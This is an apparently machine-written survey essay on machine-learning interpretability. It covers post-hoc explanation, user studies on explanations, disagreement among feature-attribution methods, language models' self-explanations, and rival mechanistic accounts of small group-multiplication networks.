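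One piece of his evidence is also weaker than he suggests. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that two variables predict reoffending about as accurately as an American risk tool that uses 137. He says instead that the two variables could predict the tool's output. Two systems that are each correct for about two thirds of the people they assess could disagree on as many as two thirds of them, so a simple rule with the same accuracy as the tool may be a bad explanation of it.

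*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) attacks this approach more directly. It argues that giving a decision-maker's reasons assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that whoever gives the reasons can answer questions about why the decision-maker thought them good. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. The paper recommends treating the output of these methods as causal explanations, because talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead users to rely on a model too much. Zerilli could reply that he uses the words only by analogy. The warning still seems sound, since a customer who receives a letter about the system's "reasons" won't know that the word is an analogy.

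### From the model to the world

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) also compares models with people, but is about science. Experts often make reliable judgements and then explain them inaccurately. Studies found, for instance, that what chess players paid attention to often differed from the reasoning they reported. Scientists still learn from experts, and Oh thinks they can also learn from approximate explanations of models if they state the limits of the approximation and test the resulting ideas against evidence. He calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits.

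This makes Kvanvig's requirement of awareness part of scientific method, and scientists are much better placed to meet it than loan applicants. But the defence covers only methods that already work to some extent, because Oh assumes that the methods do better than random guessing.

His answer to Rudin is also unconvincing. He argues that an interpretable model is itself a simplified representation of the world, so anyone who accepts its imperfect match with the world should also accept a post-hoc explanation's imperfect match with a model. But if a bank uses a small decision tree, the tree determines its decisions, so explaining them by citing the tree's rules is exactly correct even if the tree is bad at predicting who will repay. With an opaque model and an approximate explanation, the bank can be wrong both about whether a customer will repay and about why it refused her.

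Two years later, Oh and Jin narrowed the defence. They argue that even if a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, scientists could not conclude that the phenomenon works the way the model does. Testing the model only compares its predictions with outcomes, and testing the explanation only compares it with the model. Neither test checks what produces the outcomes in the world, so making both tests stricter would not help.

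For example, a doctor who read a faithful explanation of the pneumonia models and concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have been wrong. To see the mistake, the doctor would have needed to know about intensive care, which neither the models nor the explanation included.

Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, and that this can amount to objectual understanding of the phenomenon. Even then, scientists need outside evidence or theory to separate promising suggestions from accidents of the training data. This is awkward for the proposal that interpretability is objectual understanding, because people can have some objectual understanding from statistical connections alone, and researchers could therefore claim that almost any partly successful method provides it. To make the claim informative, they would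 have to add whether the understanding is of the model or the world, and which questions it enables someone to answer.

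## Experiments since 2018 on whether kinds of interpretability come apart

Several experiments since 2018 bear on whether interpretability is one property or several. If it is several, a change that improves one of them should sometimes leave another unchanged or make it worse, whereas the effects of a single property should mostly rise and fall together.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

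Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the explanation, as when doctors use it to diagnose patients. In a *human-grounded* one, people do a simplified task, such as guessing what a model will predict. In a *functionally grounded* one, researchers calculate a proxy, such as how closely a surrogate imitates the original model, without testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution.

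Gilpin and colleagues note that simplified tasks are mainly useful when it is hard to recruit the system's intended users. Simpler evaluations can replace tests in real use only if the two give similar results, and a pluralist has reason to doubt that they do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction, reports that most evaluations of these methods involve no people and that tests in real use are still rare.

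### House prices with a visible or a hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four human-grounded experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The researchers varied only whether participants saw the model's weights or just its output, and whether the model used all eight facts or only floor area and number of bathrooms. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments.

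The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and in a fifth group without a model. They practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Let $m$ be the model's prediction, $u_m$ the person's guess at it, $u_a$ the person's estimate of the price and $a$ the actual price. The researchers measured

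$$|m-u_m|, \qquad |m-u_a|, \qquad |a-u_a|$$

which show how badly people predicted the model, how far they departed from its advice and how wrong they were about the price.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice the model overpricing an apartment. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. Anyone who noticed this should have estimated a price well below the model's.

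| Experiment | People | What changed | Predicting the model | Following its advice | Correcting its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Best with two visible weights | No difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Best with two visible weights | No difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | Not measured | No difference | No difference |
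| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Not measured | Not tested | Worse with visible weights, but only without the warning |

(The column on advice compares the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one. The results on errors in the first two experiments are for the apartment with three bathrooms.)

People who saw the two weights were the best at predicting the model's output. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw eight weights were the worst at it, so showing people a model's weights seems to help them predict its output only when there are few weights.

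The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so following it would generally have helped them. People who saw the simple model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden, complicated one, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. That difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment. The third experiment instead measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's, as a share of the distance between the two, and also showed no difference.

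With the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its absurd prediction. The researchers suspected that seeing so many numbers distracted them from the apartment itself. People may also have stuck too closely to their own guesses of what the model would predict. Those who couldn't see inside the model guessed too low because they wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout. They understood the model less well but priced the apartment more accurately.

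In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested the first explanation by removing the guessing step, using only the two-feature model and telling half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among participants who weren't told, those who saw the weights did worse again, but there was no significant difference among those who were told.

Showing people the two-feature model's weights improved one ability and, when they got no warning, impaired another, as pluralism predicts. A defender of a single concept could reply that spotting a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms requires paying attention to the apartment, not understanding the model, so catching errors is something interpretability may help with rather than a kind of interpretability. That seems fair, especially since a short warning removed the difference. But the reply also implies that a hospital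 can't assume its doctors will catch a model's mistakes just because they can read the model.

The researchers had designed the traps by reading the weights. They saw that the model gave bathrooms a large weight and worked out which apartments it would get wrong. The same weights helped experts foresee errors but made it harder for laypeople to catch them. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one neighbourhood, so results may differ for other users and tasks.

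### Fraud analysts in 2026

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar recent study, and it is closer to real use. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Reviewers saw a model's risk score, usually with an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The explanations came from eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a feature when calculating the prediction without it.

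The researchers scored the versions on two common tests of faithfulness. The deletion test removes features in order of supposed importance and measures how quickly the model's certainty falls, with lower scores being better. The insertion test puts features back in the same order, with higher scores being better. The table shows four of the eight versions. The last three columns are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference. The clarity column compares each version with the average explanation, while the confidence and accuracy columns compare it with no explanation.

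| What replaces a missing feature | Deletion | Insertion | Rated clear | Confidence | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values from records with a chosen prediction | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Values that each come from a random record | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar records | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

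Reviewers found the version with the best deletion score the least clear of the eight, and they also found the version with the best insertion score confusing. The clearest version was not the one that raised confidence most. Three versions clearly raised confidence, but none reliably improved decisions. This is worrying because people may rely on a model more without getting better at judging it. With only 37 reviewers, the accuracy estimates are rough, and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

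Other studies found similar gaps. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that automatic scores for counterfactual explanations agreed only weakly with people's judgements of quality. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested well-written explanations on five tasks and found that an explanation can be high in quality without being useful. The judges in that study were language models, however, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model standing in for a person can predict another model's answer without using the explanation, in which case its success is not evidence about the explanation.

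### How often explanation methods disagree

People who use explanation methods often find that two explanations of the same prediction look different. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because LIME's weights and Shapley values are different quantities. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

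Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. In a constructed example, two methods explain why a model refused a loan:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | Income (for refusal) | Debt (for refusal) | Age (against) |
| Method B | Debt (for refusal) | Income (against) | Age (against) |

How much the two methods disagree depends on what one compares. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that both methods list, here 3/3. *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position, here just age, so it is 1/3. *Sign agreement* counts shared features with the same direction, whatever their position, and is 2/3. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and direction, and is 1/3. The other two measures compare how the methods order any chosen set of features. For these three features, the *rank correlation* is 0.5,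 and the share of pairs in the same order is 2/3.

The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and four methods based on the derivatives of the model's output. They used data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several people. For the news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. For the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on patches, but 0.001 between two of the derivative methods on single pixels.

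In a separate online study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations. When the explanations disagreed, participants often declined to choose, but when KernelSHAP was an option they picked it two thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is dangerous, since an explanation that exposes a strange fault in a model will usually be the less intuitive one.

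Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

More recent work has looked for the causes of disagreement between explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, points out that a single method can also produce conflicting explanations when its settings change.

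### Different questions or a contradiction?

Some of these disagreements disappear once people say what they are asking. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, complains that everyone wants faithful explanations but few say what the explanations should be faithful to. He imagines that a model unexpectedly diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease. Jack may want to know what led the model to this answer, or what in his body causes the disease. A doctor could lower only the heart rate in Jack's record and see whether the diagnosis changes. This reveals something about the model, but perhaps nothing about Jack, because a patient with that combination of values may be biologically impossible.

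Watson applies this to a long dispute over how to measure a feature's importance. *Marginal* measures change one feature as if it were independent of the others, which critics say produces absurd cases. For example, a method that measures the importance of pregnancy by shuffling its values among the records may test the model on pregnant men. If the model does badly on them, pregnancy looks important even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. *Conditional* measures preserve the relationships between features, but their critics say they describe the data instead of the model.

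Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with a high income and ignores where they live. Half the applicants have high incomes, and all of them, but no one else, live in the north of the city. An approved applicant from the north has a score of 1 and the average is 0.5, so Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between her income and her address.

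- If missing values come from random records, knowing her address alone leaves the expected score at 0.5. Income gets 0.5 and address gets 0.
- If missing values come from records that match what is known about her, her address alone raises the expected score to 1, and so does her income. Each gets 0.25.

An auditor who asks whether the model uses people's addresses should believe the first answer. The second correctly describes how much one could infer about the decision from her address. Watson says that recognising that the two answers address different questions "dissolves" the dispute. He recommends marginal measures for audits and conditional ones for discovery, which he says also requires a model of what causes what.

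Sarpong and Commey argue more sweepingly that disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions, and that asking which explanation is correct is usually "ill-posed". *GRANITE* (2026), which proposes a way to find where explanations agree, is stricter. It doesn't count a difference between a local and a global explanation as disagreement, because they describe different things, but it does count differences that come from how methods treat missing features. This seems the better view for the bank's applicant. "Did my address count against me?" is a well-posed question, and if two methods are both meant to answer it, at least one of the two sets of numbers above gives the wrong answer.

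### Testing methods that answer the same question

Pluralism therefore justifies only some disagreements between explanations. One person Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen one explanation in which a past bankruptcy counted towards a refusal and another in which it counted against a refusal. If both are supposed to show what would happen if only the bankruptcy were removed, someone can check them by deleting it from the record and running the model again.

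The same approach works for scores. Sarpong and Commey discuss the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, where the curve is almost flat. A plain derivative gives the input a score of 0.034. The method called integrated gradients averages the derivatives on the way from a baseline, here 0, and gives 0.993. Treating each score as the effect of changing $x$ by one unit gives these forecasts:

| Change in $x$ | True fall in $f$ | Forecast from the derivative | Forecast from integrated gradients |
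|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.99 | 0.00035 | 0.00034 | 0.0099 |
| From 1 to 0 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

Neither method is better in general, but for each change one method's forecast is nearly perfect and the other's is wrong by a factor of almost 30. A standard measure called *infidelity* averages the squared errors of such forecasts over a chosen set of changes. Choosing the changes determines which question is being asked, and the result is then a matter of fact.

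Other tests need no agreed formula. One compares a method's explanations of a trained network with its explanations of a random one. Guided backpropagation failed this test because its explanations hardly changed. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, confirm that the model relies on it, and check which methods find it. This test is especially useful because researchers know the right answer in advance. Researchers also need to test rival accounts of a network's internal mechanism, since these are meant to describe the same steps.

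Agreement between methods is weaker evidence. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, are pluralists who think different purposes call for different types of explanation. They still want methods to agree in comparable contexts, but only after each method gives consistent results by itself, because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Watson thinks that people, whatever their purpose, should not rely on explanations that haven't passed severe tests, and he complains that most methods come with no estimate of how often they err.

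### When a local explanation says anything about a model

A local explanation can be correct and still reveal almost nothing. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define what it would take for it to be informative. Suppose someone knows only that a model $f$ belongs to some family of functions. Once they see its prediction for a record $x_0$, they can rule out every function that gives a different prediction. Call the remaining set $F_{\text{predict}}$. An explanation then rules out more functions and leaves $F_{\text{explain}}$. It is informative if

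$$\text{Rad}(F_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(F_{\text{predict}})$$

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. Merely excluding some functions is not enough. The remaining ones must be simpler as a group.

By this definition, derivatives and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable, and Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size. For derivatives, this is because one can infer little about a curve from its slope at one point if the curve can bend arbitrarily sharply just beyond that point. The explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple enough, for example if it changes slowly or is a shallow tree, or if they are guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the record.

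Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, current local explanations are "meaningless". That conclusion is too strong for some questions. A true counterfactual explanation still gives a refused applicant a fact about the model, even though the remaining functions are as complex as before. But the fact helps her only if it still holds when she applies again, and by then other things about her will have changed.

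In October 2026, Günther, Szabados and colleagues from the group proposed a remedy in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She is assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but either assumption could be wrong. With a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), exceeding the recommended change can turn an approval back into a refusal.

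An explanation card would state such limits. The paper's example, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, is a card for an applicant advised to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, the advice still holds if the applicant saves more, provided they don't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also states that the same advice would go to other applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

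The proposal makes the bank responsible for saying what people can conclude from an explanation, so they don't have to work it out themselves. This suits pluralism well, because the bank has to state on each card which question it answers. The limits on what people can conclude are fairly easy to calculate for a decision tree but will be harder to calculate for a large model. A card also gives people more to read, and the house-price experiments are a reason to test whether applicants notice the part that applies to them.

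### Language models' explanations of themselves

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that these self-explanations are often highly *plausible*, meaning convincing to people, but that their faithfulness is questionable. Developers train models to write coherent and helpful text, and models tend to agree with their users, which helps make the explanations convincing. But a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any record of how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In studies the paper cites, people often found self-explanations persuasive when the answer was wrong, which could make errors harder to notice.

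Plausibility also depends on the reader. Technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may impress a layperson even when a doctor can see that the reasoning is flawed. Researchers who average the two groups' plausibility ratings would learn little about either group.

Faithfulness is difficult to test here. A common method is to delete the words that the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. But a model may still label a film review as positive after every word that expressed an opinion is gone. The explanation may have been unfaithful, or the model may fall back on other knowledge when the text is damaged. Models can also give different answers to the same question, or change an answer because of a missing comma, so a single run is weak evidence.

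Different tests of faithfulness do not always give the same result. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes experiments that made models' written reasoning more faithful on one measure, but not consistently on others. It concludes that the measures capture different notions of faithfulness. A pluralist should therefore distinguish between these notions, as well as between faithfulness and plausibility.

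Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge self-explanations by whether they help people act. They say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which doesn't fit very well with their suggestion that people assess self-explanations as arguments rather than as reports of how the model reasoned. If a model cites a blood test in favour of a diagnosis, a doctor can check the test and decide whether it supports the diagnosis, even if the model reached its answer another way. The doctor does need a faithful explanation to predict whether the model will repeat a mistake with the next patient.

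*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour. People and language models try to predict what the model will do, both before and after they see its explanations. Without the earlier predictions, a useless explanation could look good because the predictor already knew the answers.

### What an evaluation has to report

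Lipton advised researchers to pick a definition and show that their method meets it. If "interpretable" covers several concepts, an evaluation needs to state five things for readers to know what it has shown. The example is an invented test of explanations for fraud analysts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| User | Professional analysts with at least a year's experience |
| Question | Is the model's score wrong in this case? |
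| Virtue | Relevance to the decision |
| Measure | The share of wrong scores that analysts overrule, minus the share of right scores that they overrule |
| Threshold | At least five percentage points better than with the score alone |

The question should include any assumptions the answer depends on, such as what replaces a missing feature. *GFGE* similarly recommends recording the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation. The measure also has to suit the virtue being tested. Analysts' confidence, for example, would be a bad measure in this test, because it can rise while their decisions stay the same.

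Researchers can easily neglect to set a threshold for how large an effect must be to matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came close to setting one when they made their first experiment large enough to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested for statistical significance, which does not show whether an effect is large enough to matter. A trivial improvement can be significant in a large enough study, and a valuable one may not be significant in a small study. Researchers should set the threshold before they see the results.

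A bank that wants the same explanation to serve both applicants and auditors needs a separate set of five entries for each group and should not average the results.

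## Two conflicting accounts of one small network, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, two groups of researchers gave incompatible explanations of how the same kind of network does its calculations. Two explanations of a model can both be right if they answer different questions, but these answered the same one. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks in the same way, found almost no sign of matrix multiplication, and concluded that the networks check which sets the right answer belongs to.

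### Networks that combine shuffles

The task comes from group theory. A group is a collection of operations that can be undone, in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single operation in the collection. The six shuffles of three cards form a small group. If the cards start in the order ABC, each shuffle can be named after the order it produces, so BAC swaps the first two cards and ACB swaps the last two. Doing BAC and then ACB gives BCA, while doing ACB first gives CAB.

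Both groups of researchers mainly studied shuffles of five cards. There are 120 of these, which makes 14,400 pairs to combine. The network receives two shuffles as arbitrary labels, passes them through one layer of 128 hidden units and gives each of the 120 possible results a score. The result with the highest score is its answer. The network first memorises the training pairs, and much later it suddenly starts getting the other pairs right.

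Researchers train neural networks to shuffle cards, a task that doesn't require one, because mathematicians understand groups very well and because researchers can test the network on every possible input, which they can't do with a language model.

### Two ways to reach the same answer

A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For three cards, one can use grids of zeros and ones that show where each card goes. For BAC followed by ACB, with the first shuffle on the right, the calculation is

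$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the product is the grid for BCA.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer and compares the product with every possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies the product by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest for the right answer. With these grids, the trace is the number of places where the product's arrangement and the answer's arrangement have the same card.

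(One can break these grids down into smaller representations, and the networks used the smaller ones. For five cards, the commonest were a set of 4×4 matrices and the *sign*, a single number that is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.)

Stander and colleagues' account uses *cosets* rather than matrices. In this example, a coset is a set such as "all the shuffles that put B first". Suppose the first shuffle moves B to position $p$, and the second moves whatever is in position $q$ to the front. B ends up in front only if $p = q$. One hidden unit can calculate $\max(0, p-q)$ and another $\max(0, q-p)$, so one of them is active unless $p = q$. When one is active, the network raises the score of every arrangement that doesn't start with B. With nine such pairs of units, one for each card and position, only the right arrangement gets all the increases.

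If each active pair adds one point, the two mechanisms score the candidates for BAC followed by ACB like this:

| Candidate | Score from matrices | Score from cosets |
|---|---|---|
| BCA (correct) | 3 | 6 |
| ACB, BAC or CBA | 1 | 4 |
| ABC or CAB | 0 | 3 |

The second score is always three points higher than the first, so the ranking is the same. In this idealised version, nobody could tell from the network's answers which mechanism produced them. The two accounts agree on Zednik's what-question and disagree on his how-question.

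### The evidence for each account

Chughtai and colleagues analyzed one five-card network in detail. Two representations, the 4×4 one and the sign, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the error on test pairs by 70%. The weights applied to the inputs could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, as many as a 4×4 matrix and a single number require. The researchers could also reconstruct the product matrix almost perfectly from the hidden units. When they removed the 4×4 product from the hidden activity, the error rose from nearly zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

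This is good evidence that the hidden units contain the product and that the network depends on it. It is weaker evidence that the units compute the product by multiplying matrices, because Chughtai and colleagues worked out that step only for the sign, where it just means multiplying 1s and −1s.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. They started from subgroups, which are smaller groups of shuffles within the full group, such as those that leave the first card in place. Each subgroup divides the shuffles into sets called cosets. Five cards have only 156 subgroups, so the researchers could check every hidden unit against all of them. For over 99% of the units, they found a subgroup for which the unit's input varied less within cosets than it did overall. Usually it hardly varied within them at all. Removing the units that didn't fit this pattern didn't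 change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

More than one theory could fit such observations, so they also damaged the networks in ways whose effects they could predict from the coset account. For example, reversing the signs of both $p$ and $q$ doesn't change whether $p - q$ is zero, but reversing only the sign of $p$ can. The next table shows the networks' accuracy after each change.

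| Change to the network | Five-card shuffles | Clock with 53 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace $\max(0,x)$ with the absolute value of $x$ | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

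The five-card results are what Stander and colleagues expected. The last column comes from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the tests on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, the group these networks learn has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only the operation that does nothing. The networks therefore can't be using the coset mechanism, yet every change affected them in the same direction as the five-card networks. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it.

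Stander and colleagues had emphasized that replacing $\max(0,x)$ with $|x|$ improves the network, which they thought the representation account could not predict. Wu and colleagues found a simpler reason. Since $\max(0,x)$ equals $(x+|x|)/2$, and the $x$ terms cancel when the network sums its units, using $|x|$ only doubles what is left.

### Why both groups saw what they saw

Wu and colleagues looked at the weights again and found a structure that accounts for both patterns. For three cards, it can be pictured as a triangle whose corners are the three positions. Each shuffle is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, described by a 2×2 matrix. Combining shuffles means multiplying their matrices, the pattern Chughtai and colleagues noticed. The shuffles that put B in front are those that take the second corner to the first, and they form a coset, the pattern Stander and colleagues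 noticed. For five cards, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

Let $\rho(x)$ be the matrix for shuffle $x$, and let $b$ and $b'$ be any two of the points. To combine $x$ and $y$, with $y$ done first, the network gives a candidate $z$ a score of roughly

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b^\top \rho(z)\, b'\big)\,\max\big(0,\; b^\top \rho(x)\,a - a^\top \rho(y)\,b'\big)$$

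The direction $a$ is the same in every term and turns points into numbers, as the positions $p$ and $q$ did in the card example. The difference inside the brackets is zero if the combined shuffle takes $b'$ to $b$. If the difference is positive, the unit is active and lowers the scores of the candidates that would take $b'$ to $b$.

The representation matrices are in the weights, and the units respond to cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a single unit's input weights have the structure they describe if and only if those weights show both of the earlier patterns. Both earlier groups had missed how the units fit together, with a unit for each pair of points and one shared direction. The new account seems closer to the coset account on the disputed step, since no unit multiplies two matrices.

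It also explains why, across 50 networks, one 4×4 representation turned up much more often than another of the same size, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. The first can work with a set of five points, which takes at least $5^2 = 25$ units, but the second needs ten points and so at least 100 units.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can fit a network's weights well without showing why the network gets the right answers. Wu and colleagues therefore used a method called compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The method is based on the idea that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove it is accurate without trying every input.

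A program called a verifier takes the network and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, as a percentage. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. The verifier first builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the next-highest score. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by five points in the ideal network and the differences could reduce that lead by at most three, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by six, the verifier can't guarantee a right answer for that input, although the network may still give one.

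A good explanation makes the first step faster. In Wu and colleagues' ideal network, the correct answer has the same margin over the others for every pair of shuffles, so checking one pair is enough. Their verifier's work grows with the square of the number of shuffles, compared with the cube for trying every input.

They trained 100 five-card networks and compared the results:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
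|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The coset account | 0% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average over two very different groups of networks. In 55 of them, Wu and colleagues found the structure they had described, and the average guarantee was 91.7%. In the other 45, they could see that the structure was missing, either because the direction $a$ varied between units or because some pairs of points had no unit, and their proofs guaranteed nothing. That counts in favour of the method, because an explanation shouldn't score well on a network it doesn't apply to.

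The zero for the coset account is only weak evidence against it, though a high guarantee would have been strong evidence for it. The account leaves a lot unspecified, such as how strongly a unit should respond when the answer lies outside its coset, and the verifier had to assume the worst case each time. Wu and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, since nobody has a rule for turning an informal explanation into a proof. They give no separate figure for the representation account, so the proofs don't rank the two original accounts against each other.

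### Virtues as signs of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their 2025 paper with this dispute and ask how researchers should choose between rival explanations of a network. They propose judging explanations by about a dozen virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable it makes the evidence. Kuhn adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. Under nomological accounts, a good explanation should appeal to general laws.

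They give formulas for most of the virtues. If $x$ is the evidence that researchers had when they devised an explanation $E$, then its accuracy is the probability of that evidence if $E$ is true:

$$\text{Accuracy}(E) = P(x \mid E)$$

*Co-explanation* measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations $x_i$ together than one at a time:

$$\text{Co-explanation}(E) = \log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

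For example, suppose two hidden units are each inactive for half of all inputs, and a researcher finds both inactive at once. If the units are independent, the probability of this is 1/4, the product of their separate probabilities, so the co-explanation is log 1, or zero. If both units test for the same coset and are always inactive together, the probability is 1/2, twice that product, so the co-explanation is log 2.

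An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ is a measure of complexity. Deutsch's example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could swap in other gods and predict the same winters. If one changes the tilt of the earth's axis, however, the predicted seasons change too. Swapping one god for another leaves the formula's value the same, so the definition captures Deutsch's idea only if ties don't count as a maximum.

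Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure simplicity by *parsimony* (the number of things mentioned), *conciseness* (the length of the description) and *complexity* (the length of the shortest program). These measures can rank the two accounts of the group networks differently. For a typical five-card network, the representation account mentions two representations, while the coset account of the larger representation mentions 25 cosets. But writing out that representation takes 120 matrices with 16 numbers each, while describing a coset takes a few words, and a short program could generate either the matrices or the cosets.

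Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually measure simplicity by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using the length of the description instead gave researchers a principled way to decide how many features the list should contain, and stopped features from splitting into needlessly narrow ones.

A list of every step in a network's calculation fails these standards. It is too long, it predicts nothing new, and it is easy to vary, because slightly changing one weight usually doesn't change what the network does.

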